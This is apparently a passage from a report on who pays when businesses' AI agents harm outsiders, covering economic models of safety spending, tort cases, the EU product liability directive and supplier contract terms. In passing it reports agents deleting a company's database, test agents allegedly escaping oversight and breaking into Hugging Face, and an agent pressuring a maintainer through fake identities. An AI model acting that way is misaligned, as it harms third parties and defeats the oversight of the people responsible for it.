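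Herbosch also gives a reason to make firms pay for only part of the harm. Some of an agent's benefits go to people who never pay for them, such as patients who later take a drug it helped discover. A firm that bears all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may use the agent too little. But paying for less of the harm also makes the firm less careful with the agents it does use, and it shifts losses to people who can do nothing about them, as Herbosch acknowledges. A subsidy would encourage use without weakening care, and Herbosch suggests funding this with public money or insurance.

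### When competition makes firms spend more

Competition can also increase spending on safeguards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad advice about cancellation terms.

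Safety spending in this model buys training data. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of training examples the firm collects and n is the number the provider collects. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The provider's examples help every firm, but because ρ is less than 1 they do less for any particular firm's task than the firm's own examples would.

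Tsoy finds that the firms do more to make their chatbots safe than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, including the provider's. A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole doesn't gain from them because the rivals lose the same sales.

His second benchmark, which he calls market welfare, adds the benefit that consumers get from the goods they buy. Firms exceed this benchmark too, but only if competition is strong enough. The condition is γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2, where m is the number of firms and γ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar their products are. Meeting it takes at least three firms at γ = 0.8 and eight at γ = 0.5.

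The provider may do too little safety work because it recovers in fees only part of the value its work adds for the firms. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety if they negotiated together, but each negotiates alone. The provider's incentive grows with the number of firms it serves, though, and in a large enough market it may do so much that the firms add no safeguards of their own. When the provider does more, the firms cut back, but the combined level of safety never falls.

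Firms may still do too little for outsiders, because Tsoy's measure of market welfare counts accidents only as losses to firms, through fines and lost reputation, and leaves out the harm to people. In the accident model's terms, Tsoy takes the firm's share of the harm as given and asks what competition adds to it.

In an appendix, Tsoy subtracts the harm to consumers that fines do not cover. This can raise or lower the ideal level of safety spending. More training prevents accidents, but it also lowers firms' costs, so they sell more and have more opportunities to cause harm. The ideal level rises if training can prevent most of the harm, but it can fall if much of the harm would happen however good the training. This version still leaves out strangers. The same term could represent them, since it adds a harm for each unit sold, but Tsoy does not use it that way.

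Another extension makes the provider liable for accidents. Adding this liability to the firms' own gives everyone more reason to invest but leaves less profit to invest with, and the first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the harm. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety spending and profits don't change. Similarly, in Coase's example, a farmer and a cattle-raiser end up with the same herd whether or not the cattle-raiser is liable for crop damage.

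That last result holds only if firms can pay for the harm they cause. If a travel agency would go bankrupt after a bad accident, moving its liability to a rich provider lets victims collect more, so s rises. Tsoy's model leaves out bankruptcies and catastrophes, and it assumes that all firms are alike. Its findings are therefore most useful for everyday errors at solvent firms whose customers notice when something goes wrong.

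Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a more pessimistic result about agent vendors in *Delegation Rights*. They consider an agent that works inside a user's account on an online platform, for example to shop or book travel. The user, the vendor and the platform each invest in making this work, then bargain over the value it creates. The agent can also cause fraud, privacy leaks or congestion, and the vendor can reduce these risks by investing more.

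The paper compares a rule that lets the platform refuse agents with one that gives users a right to use them. Under the first rule, users and vendors invest too little because the platform can shut them out after they invest. A right to use agents reduces this problem, but according to Proposition 2, the vendor still has too little reason to make the agent safe unless there are liability rules, certification or some other correction.

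In Zhang and Xu's formula for the vendor's payoff, the vendor receives one third of the benefit of any reduction in risk but pays the whole cost of achieving it. In the worked example above, that share (s = 1/3) would mean spending of 120 and a risk of 6 per cent. The share comes from the bargaining rule, which splits the joint gains equally among three parties, and has no basis in data. It may also be too high, because they subtract harm to outsiders from the value that the three parties divide, as if those parties bore it. If a stranger bears the harm and cannot make any of them pay, none of them has a financial reason to prevent it.

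### What the evidence shows

The theory predicts weak safeguards where outsiders bear the harm. Surveys have found weak safeguards, but they don't cover who is harmed. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, published in January 2026 and cited by Trout and colleagues, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The businesses rated themselves, and a firm that uses an agent only to summarise meetings may not need a mature system.

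Trout and colleagues compare this result with a survey of underwriters, who decide which risks insurers accept, at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between the two figures. They may be right, but one survey asked businesses about autonomous agents and the other asked underwriters about AI in general. About a third of the listed contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work in insurance or broking, and would gain from a larger market for AI cover.

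In a Lloyd's Market Association survey, underwriters' confidence in safeguards varied with the question. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* reports that the survey drew 144 responses in mid-2025, 94 per cent of them from underwriters. For one scenario, the association reports that 64 per cent thought testing reduced the risk to an acceptable level "in most cases", 9 per cent thought it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 27 per cent thought it inadequate. The association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* explains that cyber insurance underwriters found it plausible that an AI malfunction could shut down a computer system, but rated the impact lower because they trusted their policyholders' precautions. The survey collected only opinions, with no data on claims or on what policyholders actually do.

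The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues relies on public documents and covers 30 agents. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of these agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. These figures don't measure spending, because a developer may run tests and keep the results private. But they do show that most buyers cannot compare agents on safety, and the argument that markets discourage firms from harming customers depends on buyers being able to do so.

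Agents' performance is a more direct sign of what developers work on. Trout and colleagues, drawing on research by Rabanser and others, report that agents' capability is improving faster than their reliability. Reliability here means that an agent behaves consistently, copes with unusual conditions and fails predictably. This is what one would expect if buyers paid for capability and outsiders bore much of the harm from unreliability. But reliability may be the harder engineering problem, in which case the gap would exist even if firms paid for every accident. Developers also have a strong reason to improve reliability because unreliable agents annoy the people who buy them.

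PocketOS also fits the theory poorly. A higher s would not have helped much, because the firm already stood to lose its own database and had misjudged the risk. Trout lists overconfidence among the reasons that firms take too little care. Making firms pay for more of the harm they cause addresses a low s, but a firm that underestimates p(x) needs better information.

### What pushes firms towards more care

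Most accidents also hurt the firm that causes them. If an accident costs the clinic chain 1,000 of its own money as well as costing others 5,000, the chain at s = 0.2 has 2,000 at stake instead of 1,000. It therefore spends 139 instead of 69, which halves the risk to 5 per cent. The ideal spending also rises, to 248, because there is more harm to prevent. A bank whose agent could lose 20,000 of the bank's own money would spend within 17 of the ideal. Self-interest therefore protects outsiders well when the same safeguard prevents both kinds of loss and the firm's own loss is large.

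A firm's self-interest protects outsiders poorly when the firm loses little from an error, as with the clinic's thirty calls to the wrong number. A search for underspending should start with errors of this kind.

Damage to a firm's reputation can act as an extra fine. After a publicised accident, a firm may lose customers who were never in danger, and so pay for harm for which no court would hold it liable. This happens only if the public learns about the accident and connects it with the firm. OpenAI's reputation suffered from the Hugging Face break-in because the victim was well known and published what had happened to it. The grocer's empty shelves, by contrast, would do little damage to the clinic's reputation.

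About 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, according to a World Economic Forum article that Trout and colleagues cite. In Shavell's terms, this restraint concerns activity more than care. The figure doesn't show whose losses the leaders had in mind. If they feared for their own operations, they may have slowed the projects that threatened the firm but continued those that threatened only other people. Some may even have been too cautious and kept error-prone manual systems longer than their customers would have liked.

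### Why nobody has measured the gap

No one seems to have directly measured how far firms' spending on agent safeguards falls short of the ideal. That would require knowing what firms spend, how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, how much harm outsiders suffer, and what share of it firms expect to pay for. Companies rarely report safeguard spending separately, because much of it is staff time for testing and approvals. Most harm to outsiders goes unrecorded, and managers don't write down what share they expect their firm to pay for, if they have worked it out at all.

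The effect of spending on risk is, in principle, the easiest of these to study. To distinguish a 2 per cent yearly risk from a 10 per cent one, researchers would need to observe about 140 similar firms at each level of spending for a year, with a complete record of their accidents. But by the estimate Trout and colleagues use, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double three times during the study, and the firms would be running different agents by the end.

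Comparing agents within the same firm might work better. Many businesses run some agents whose mistakes mainly harm the business, such as those that reconcile its accounts, and others whose mistakes mainly harm outsiders, such as those that collect debts by phone. If a firm gave the first kind tighter permissions and more human checks than the second, even where the possible harm was similar, that would be good evidence of a low s. The firm's size, skills and general attitude to risk could not explain the difference, because they would be the same for both.

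## Can the injured person recover in court?

A firm's expected bill for the harm it causes depends partly on which victims would win a lawsuit. At least one customer has won a case over a chatbot's mistake. People with less connection to the firm would find it harder to win, mainly because courts compensate physical injury much more readily than lost income alone.

### A customer who won

The customer was Jake Moffatt, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that bereaved customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in its answer ruled out applications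 after travel.

Moffatt booked full-price flights both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer.

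Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

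Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the full fares and the reduced ones, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The damages should have been C$670.88. The decision contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both in the airline's favour.)

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada binds only the two parties, since a small-claims tribunal sets no precedent for other courts. Other firms will probably avoid the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but they may have stronger defences. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms could protect the airline. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A firm with records of thorough testing could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care.

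Moffatt's case also concerned something a chatbot wrote, whereas the clinic's agent deleted the lorry driver's booking and told her nothing false. Her natural claim is for breach of contract, because the clinic promised her an appointment and didn't provide it. She would have to show that the clinic could have foreseen her lost earnings when it took the booking, which is fairly easy if it knew the examination was for her licence. She wouldn't have to prove anything about the agent. But the clinic's terms may limit what she can recover, and a week's earnings may not justify the cost of a lawyer.

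### Lost money and the duty of care

The grocer and the man with the phone have no contract with the clinic, so they would normally have to sue for negligence, which requires both a duty of care and proof of carelessness.

If a clinic replaces its receptionist with an AI agent, a person harmed by the agent may find it harder to prove carelessness. An employer has to pay for harm done by a careless employee even if it chose and trained her well. Courts have not so far treated AI agents as employees, so the injured person would have to prove that people at the clinic were at fault, for instance because they gave the agent too much freedom or never checked its work.

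His claim would probably fail earlier, on the duty of care. The general duty to be careful applies to actions that create a risk of physical harm, not to those that risk only financial loss. Lawyers call financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property "pure economic loss". Farnsworth (2016) explains in *The Economic Loss Rule* when American courts compensate it. He was the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's summary of this area of law, which judges often consult.

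In one of his examples, a trucker carelessly tries to pass under a low bridge and destroys it, and a restaurant on the far side loses its customers. The bridge's owner can sue the trucker, but the restaurant's owner can't.

Farnsworth gives two main reasons for denying such claims. The first is respect for contracts. Most purely financial losses come from deals that go wrong, and people who make deals can buy insurance or negotiate better terms in advance. If the side that lost money could ignore the contract and sue for negligence, neither side could rely on what they had agreed.

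The second is that financial losses spread. A badly driven car endangers the people near it, but when a bridge is lost, every business that depended on it loses money. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Economists add that one business's loss is often another's gain, because diners who cannot reach one restaurant will eat at another. Farnsworth gives this argument little weight, since courts have not relied on it and also care about unjust transfers of wealth.

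The argument from contract is weak for people outside the clinic, such as the grocer, who could not have negotiated with a clinic he had never heard of. The worry that losses will spread is stronger in his case, because his own customers also went without their groceries, and a fault in a model that thousands of clinics use would harm many people in his position.

Neither reason applies to the man with the phone, who is one person with a definite complaint. But he lost sleep, not money, and negligence law is also cautious about compensating distress. In the United States he might do better under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which allows $500 for each unlawful call in an artificial voice without proof of loss. Thirty such calls would bring him $15,000.

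### Exceptions, and why the rule matters for agents

American courts have stated the economic loss rule in different ways, some so broad that they needed a long list of exceptions. Farnsworth prefers a narrow version, in which one party to a contract cannot sue the other in negligence for pure economic loss caused by how the other negotiated or performed the contract. Outside that situation, he thinks courts should start with no presumption for or against liability, though the law is already settled for many common cases.

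Clients can sue lawyers, accountants and other professionals for careless work. People can also sue someone who invited them to rely on a statement. For example, investors can sue an accountant who prepared a firm's audit for them, even if they have no contract with the accountant. This exception covers only statements to a limited audience, so readers cannot sue a newspaper for misprinting a share price. The rule does not apply to fraud, because people who make a deal normally assume that the other side is honest.

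Under the narrow rule, an American passenger in Moffatt's position might have lost a negligence claim because the chatbot gave its advice while the airline was selling a ticket. Farnsworth thinks, for example, that a buyer who receives careless assurances about a house's septic system must sue under the contract rather than for negligence. But some states exempt misrepresentation from the rule, so the result would depend on where the passenger sued.

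People without a claim against the careless firm can sometimes recover through a chain of contracts. The grocer could claim from the driver for the missed delivery, and the driver could try to add what she paid him to her claim against the clinic. A renter who found no car at the desk after the PocketOS deletion could claim from the rental business, which could then claim from PocketOS. This fails when a contract excuses the party in the middle or a loss is too small to pursue.

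The rule matters for agents because their mistakes, such as deleted bookings and misdirected payments, usually cost people only money. A firm whose agent crashed a delivery van would owe the ordinary duty to anyone the van hit. Deleted data is a harder case. If a court treats the data as property, its owner can sue, as the bridge's owner could, but people who merely relied on the data are still in the restaurant's position.

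### A wider duty of care

The economic loss rule seldom protects people who deliberately cause harm. Someone who steals money or commits fraud has to compensate the victims even if they lost only money. An AI model can do similar things without any person intending it, and the victim may then have only a negligence claim, which the rule can bar.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that courts close this gap by widening the duty of care. Victims could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The developer would still pay only if it had been negligent, but Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the victim could put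 the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Hugging Face would clearly benefit, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it, and the company paid for forensic specialists and staff time. The maintainer whom an agent pressured through fake identities might have a claim for distress. But the clinic's driver and the grocer would gain nothing, because deleting the wrong booking is only clumsy. Most errors by business agents are probably like this.

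Confining the duty to serious misconduct partly answers Cardozo's worry because it keeps out claims over everyday mistakes, but it does not limit how many people can sue over one act. If an agent broke into a payment network and shut it down, every shop that lost a day's sales could point to conduct that would be criminal if a person did it. Courts would still need a second limit, perhaps allowing only the direct target of the attack to sue, and then the shops, like the restaurant, could not recover their losses.

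### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

A victim with a physical injury avoids the economic loss rule but still has to prove carelessness and causation. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that both are difficult to prove with AI. Even a carefully built agent makes some errors, so an error alone does not show that anyone was careless. And if someone was careless, the error might still have happened without the carelessness.

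Suppose a hospital's agent mistakenly cancels an urgent scan and the patient's illness gets worse, which a court values as a $100,000 harm. The hospital had carelessly left out a human check that would have caught 40 per cent of such mistakes. Under the usual rule, the patient must show that the check would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A 40 per cent chance is too low, so the patient gets nothing. If the check would have caught 60 per cent of such mistakes, the patient would get the full $100,000.

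Oddly, this rule means the hospital owes nothing for leaving out a check that would catch less than half of mistakes, however cheap the check is. Herbosch suggests borrowing an approach from some medical cases, in which courts make a careless doctor pay for the patient's lost chance of a better outcome. The hospital would then pay $40,000 if the check would have caught 40 per cent of mistakes and $60,000 if it would have caught 60 per cent, so it would have a financial reason to add even an imperfect check.

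### Agents as products in the United States

An injured person may be able to sue the agent's maker under product liability, which applies stricter rules to companies that sell defective products. American courts have not fully settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app proceed at an early stage, but only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas its chatbot expressed.

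Even if an AI system counts as a product, its maker is not always strictly liable for the harm it causes. According to Herbosch, strict liability applies to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor in one car. Most bad AI outputs come from training, which courts are likely to treat as part of the design. For a design defect, the victim generally has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence.

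Makers must also warn of their products' risks. A warning that the agent sometimes confuses surnames would help the clinic, but the driver would never see it.

Product liability is also hard to use when the only loss is money. Farnsworth contrasts a toaster that explodes with one that won't toast. Anyone the first toaster injures can sue its maker under product liability, while the owner of the second has to rely on the contract. Product liability also covers damage to property other than the product itself. An agent that loses bookings is usually more like the toaster that won't toast, but many of the people it harms have no contract with anyone who made or sold it.

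### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and makes clear that software is covered. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules, although a large enough update should bring them under the new ones. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered, so the directive also covers an agent that a clinic uses over the internet.

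Article 5 of the directive gives a right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, even if that person never bought it or knew it existed. This is wider than the description in Pliauskaite's chart, which says the directive protects consumers. Companies cannot claim. The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless.

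The directive is much less generous about the kinds of loss it covers.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work |
| Income lost because of one of the harms above | Yes |
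| Lost money alone | No |

If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could therefore claim the cost of recovering them. The car rental businesses that lost their records could not, because they are companies and used the records for work. The clinic's driver is a natural person, but she could not claim either, because she lost only income. The man with the phone would need a medical diagnosis to claim.

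The injured person mainly sues the manufacturer, which for software means its developer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the provider of the model inside an agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these within a month of being asked. If several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and none can use a contract to escape that liability.

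A business is not strictly liable under the directive just because it uses an AI agent, although commentary often claims otherwise. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces the list of "economic operators": makers of products and components, providers of related services, authorised representatives, importers, companies that store and ship products, and distributors. A clinic that buys and uses a booking agent is none of these.

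A business can become a manufacturer, however, by building an agent for its own use, presenting another company's agent as its own product, or substantially modifying an agent and then putting it into service. Connecting a bought agent to a calendar and giving it some instructions is probably not enough. An ordinary user's liability still depends on its contracts and on national law, which usually requires fault. (Whether that should change is a question of reform.)

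The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

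Under the directive, if a product is technically complex and proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The presumptions would help greatly with the problems Herbosch describes, but not when the only loss is money.

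### False statements about strangers

Strangers have made the most progress in court when an AI system published something false about them. Defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputation, including lost business, so the economic loss rule does not bar their claims.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. The company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. In its complaint, Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract.

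Wolf River first estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

The latest reported ruling, from January 2026, decided only which court should hear the case. Google had tried to move it to federal court, but a judge found that the company had missed the 30-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota state court. Nearly two years after the contracts were cancelled, no court has decided whether Google has to pay.

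Other courts have let similar claims go ahead. In July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss an activist's suit over false AI statements (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). In September, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a suit by James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, to proceed. Google's summaries had allegedly said he was serving a life sentence (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) follows the case). Neither ruling decided whether Google is liable.

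A court in Munich went further and ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers. The court treated the AI summaries as Google's own content because the AI had rewritten what it found and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). The reasoning resembles Rivers's view of Air Canada's chatbot. The order is temporary, and Google announced an appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

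All these victims had evidence to show the court, either a screenshot or a customer who had read the false claim. Someone harmed by an AI agent may be able to show only that an appointment went unfilled.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and makes no distinction between a model provider and a clinic.

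AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. The claimant still has to prove every part of the case, and the economic loss rule is unchanged. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants keep their other defences and can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

A firm may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which could let much of the barred argument back in. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of the bill, that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users foresee, and that courts may then struggle with ideas such as foreseeability and blame. But now that incidents have become public, it is harder for a firm to claim that it could not have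 foreseen an agent misusing broad permissions.

Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models it tested were dangerous, yet ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

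Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case has just begun, and the allegations remain unproven.

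A public nuisance is an interference with something the public shares, such as the pollution of a river. Farnsworth explains that private claimants can also sue over a public nuisance to recover purely financial losses, but only if their injury differs in kind from everyone else's. Hugging Face could presumably meet that test, though its chief executive has said he does not intend to sue. The non-profit that sued in September over staff time diverted to precautions may find it harder, because thousands of other organisations probably spent time on the same precautions.

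Penalties in the state's case would go to public funds, not to the victims. They would still give OpenAI a reason to take more care, since a firm's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. But an attorney general is unlikely to bring such a case over a few hundred lost appointments.

### When several companies' agents interact

All these claims become harder when more than one agent is involved. A business may use a coordinating agent that divides a job into parts and, as the work proceeds, chooses specialist agents from other companies to do them. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer and don't work for this arrangement.

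Suppose the clinic's booking agent receives the text "Please cancel, Smith" and passes it to a second company's agent, which looks up the patient. The second agent returns two Smiths in order of their next appointment, and a third company's agent deletes the first name on the list. Each agent's action is defensible, but the driver loses her booking because of how the three actions combined.

Product liability has rules for defective components, but they assume a manufacturer chose the parts. Here an agent chose them while it was working, and the clinic may not know which ones it used. Srinivasan adds that most systems keep no full record of what the agents passed to one another. Without that record, a court has no basis for dividing the blame.

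The usual standard of proof makes this worse, because the claimant must show that a particular company was more likely than not responsible. If the evidence shows that one of three software companies was at fault but not which one, each has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, and the claimant will lose against all of them. Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless, whereas two of the three software companies may have done nothing wrong.

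Srinivasan thinks AB 316 leaves open which of the three companies can no longer argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law's wording seems to cover any of them whose system allegedly caused the harm. The larger gap is that the law still lets each company argue that the other two were at fault.

The driver can avoid most of this by suing the clinic for breach of contract, since it owed her an appointment regardless of which agent lost it. The clinic then has to work out which supplier to pursue. The man with the phone has no contract to sue on, only a list of thirty missed calls from a number that may belong to a company the clinic has never heard of.

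## Who pays under the contracts between suppliers and users?

If the driver wins her claim, the clinic will want to recover the money from the vendor that sold it the agent. Whether it can do so depends on their contract, which the vendor usually wrote. Similar contracts link the vendor to the model provider and to the company whose servers it rents.

### How a contract moves a loss, or keeps it in place

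An indemnity moves the cost of an outsider's claim from one company to another. Other terms leave a loss with the party that first bore it. A warranty disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law might otherwise add to the sale, often by stating that the product is sold "as is". An exclusion of indirect loss rules out compensation for knock-on harm, such as lost profits, even when the supplier has broken the contract. A liability cap limits any remaining claim, usually to the fees the customer paid over a recent period.

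In indemnity clauses, suppliers commonly promise to cover claims that their product infringes someone's intellectual property, and customers promise to cover claims over their own data or their misuse of the product. Disclaimers, exclusions and liability caps mostly protect the supplier. Some caps apply to both sides, but the supplier benefits more because its mistakes can cost a customer far more than the customer pays in fees.

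### What four suppliers publish

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models or build products on them. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that their permitted use of the service infringes intellectual property, and will pay any judgment, but it makes no such promise about other claims. The terms exclude liability for lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and they cap Anthropic's liability even if it was negligent. The copy online on 23 November 2026 is undated, but ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, gave the effective date as 17 June 2025.

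OpenAI's current agreement with businesses, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the same main features, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas (2026). In the 1 May 2025 version, OpenAI also promised that the service would work broadly as its documentation describes, and it lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Cursor, the agent vendor in the PocketOS case, has two sets of terms. Its *Terms of Service*, for people who sign up online, do not indemnify the customer. Its *Master Services Agreement* for business customers, as it stood on 12 November 2026, indemnifies them against intellectual property claims and promises that the product will perform substantially as documented. The *Terms of Service* described here match a version that took effect on 13 August 2026, when, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), Cursor moved disputes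 from arbitration to the Texas courts. A later version is dated 3 September.

Vercel, a cloud host that runs websites and applications for other companies, revised its *Terms of Service* in June 2026 to deal with AI agents.

| Supplier and version | Claims the supplier covers for the customer | Claims the customer covers for the supplier | Cap on the supplier's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Intellectual property | Over the customer's data or use that breaks the rules | 12 months' fees |
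| OpenAI, January 2026 (customer's indemnity from the May 2025 version) | Intellectual property | Over the customer's data, its applications or use that breaks the agreement | 12 months' fees |
| Cursor, sign-up terms, August 2026 | None | Over misuse, breach of the terms or infringing inputs | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Vercel, June 2026 | None | Over breach, infringing content or any "use or misuse" of the service | Apparently six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

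Even the intellectual property indemnities have gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude claims that arise from combining their service with another company's technology, which agent vendors nearly always do. Customers get even less protection for trial features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* remove the indemnity for these features and limit liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Cursor accepts no liability for its trial features.

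Suppliers may cover copyright claims more readily than an agent's mistakes because they have more control over the copyright risk. A model provider chose the training data, while its customers decide what an agent may delete or buy.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

All four suppliers make the customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal agents, called Dots, and related features. The customer is "responsible for actions [the agents] take", including purchases, and must set limits and review what the agents do.

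Vercel requires customers to accept that they are legally bound by the actions its AI features take within their settings, and by the actions of any other company's agent they have given access. Customers who turn on Cursor's feature for running code without asking anyone first assume all the risks, including outages and lost data. Anthropic's business terms have no clause about AI agents, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should check the results. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) explicitly make the user responsible for the actions Claude takes.

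Cursor's current terms date from after the PocketOS deletion, so they do not determine what PocketOS can recover. A company that turns on automatic execution under these terms accepts the risk of losing its database.

These clauses apply only between the supplier and the customer, so they don't by themselves make the clinic liable to the man with the phone. But an indemnity can require a customer to cover a stranger's claim against its supplier. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the applications they built on its models, and the cap did not limit this duty. If the man with the phone sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI could have required the agent vendor to pay.

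Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, found in January 2025 that many model providers imposed one-way indemnities on companies that build purchasing agents, along with unlimited liability for some claims. Other providers had more balanced terms. Cursor's business agreement extends its warranty disclaimers to the companies that supply its models, so a Cursor customer would also struggle to bring an implied warranty claim against those companies.

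### The gap that Clifford Chance describes

The law firm Clifford Chance argued in *Agentic AI* (February 2026) that standard technology contracts leave the deploying firm to pay when its agent harms someone else. Its examples are wrong orders sent to suppliers, biased rejections of job applicants, misleading statements to customers and illegal use of personal data, any of which could lead to a claim against the deploying firm. The usual indemnity covers only intellectual property, so the deploying firm has no clear way to pass the cost on to the supplier, even if it configured the agent correctly.

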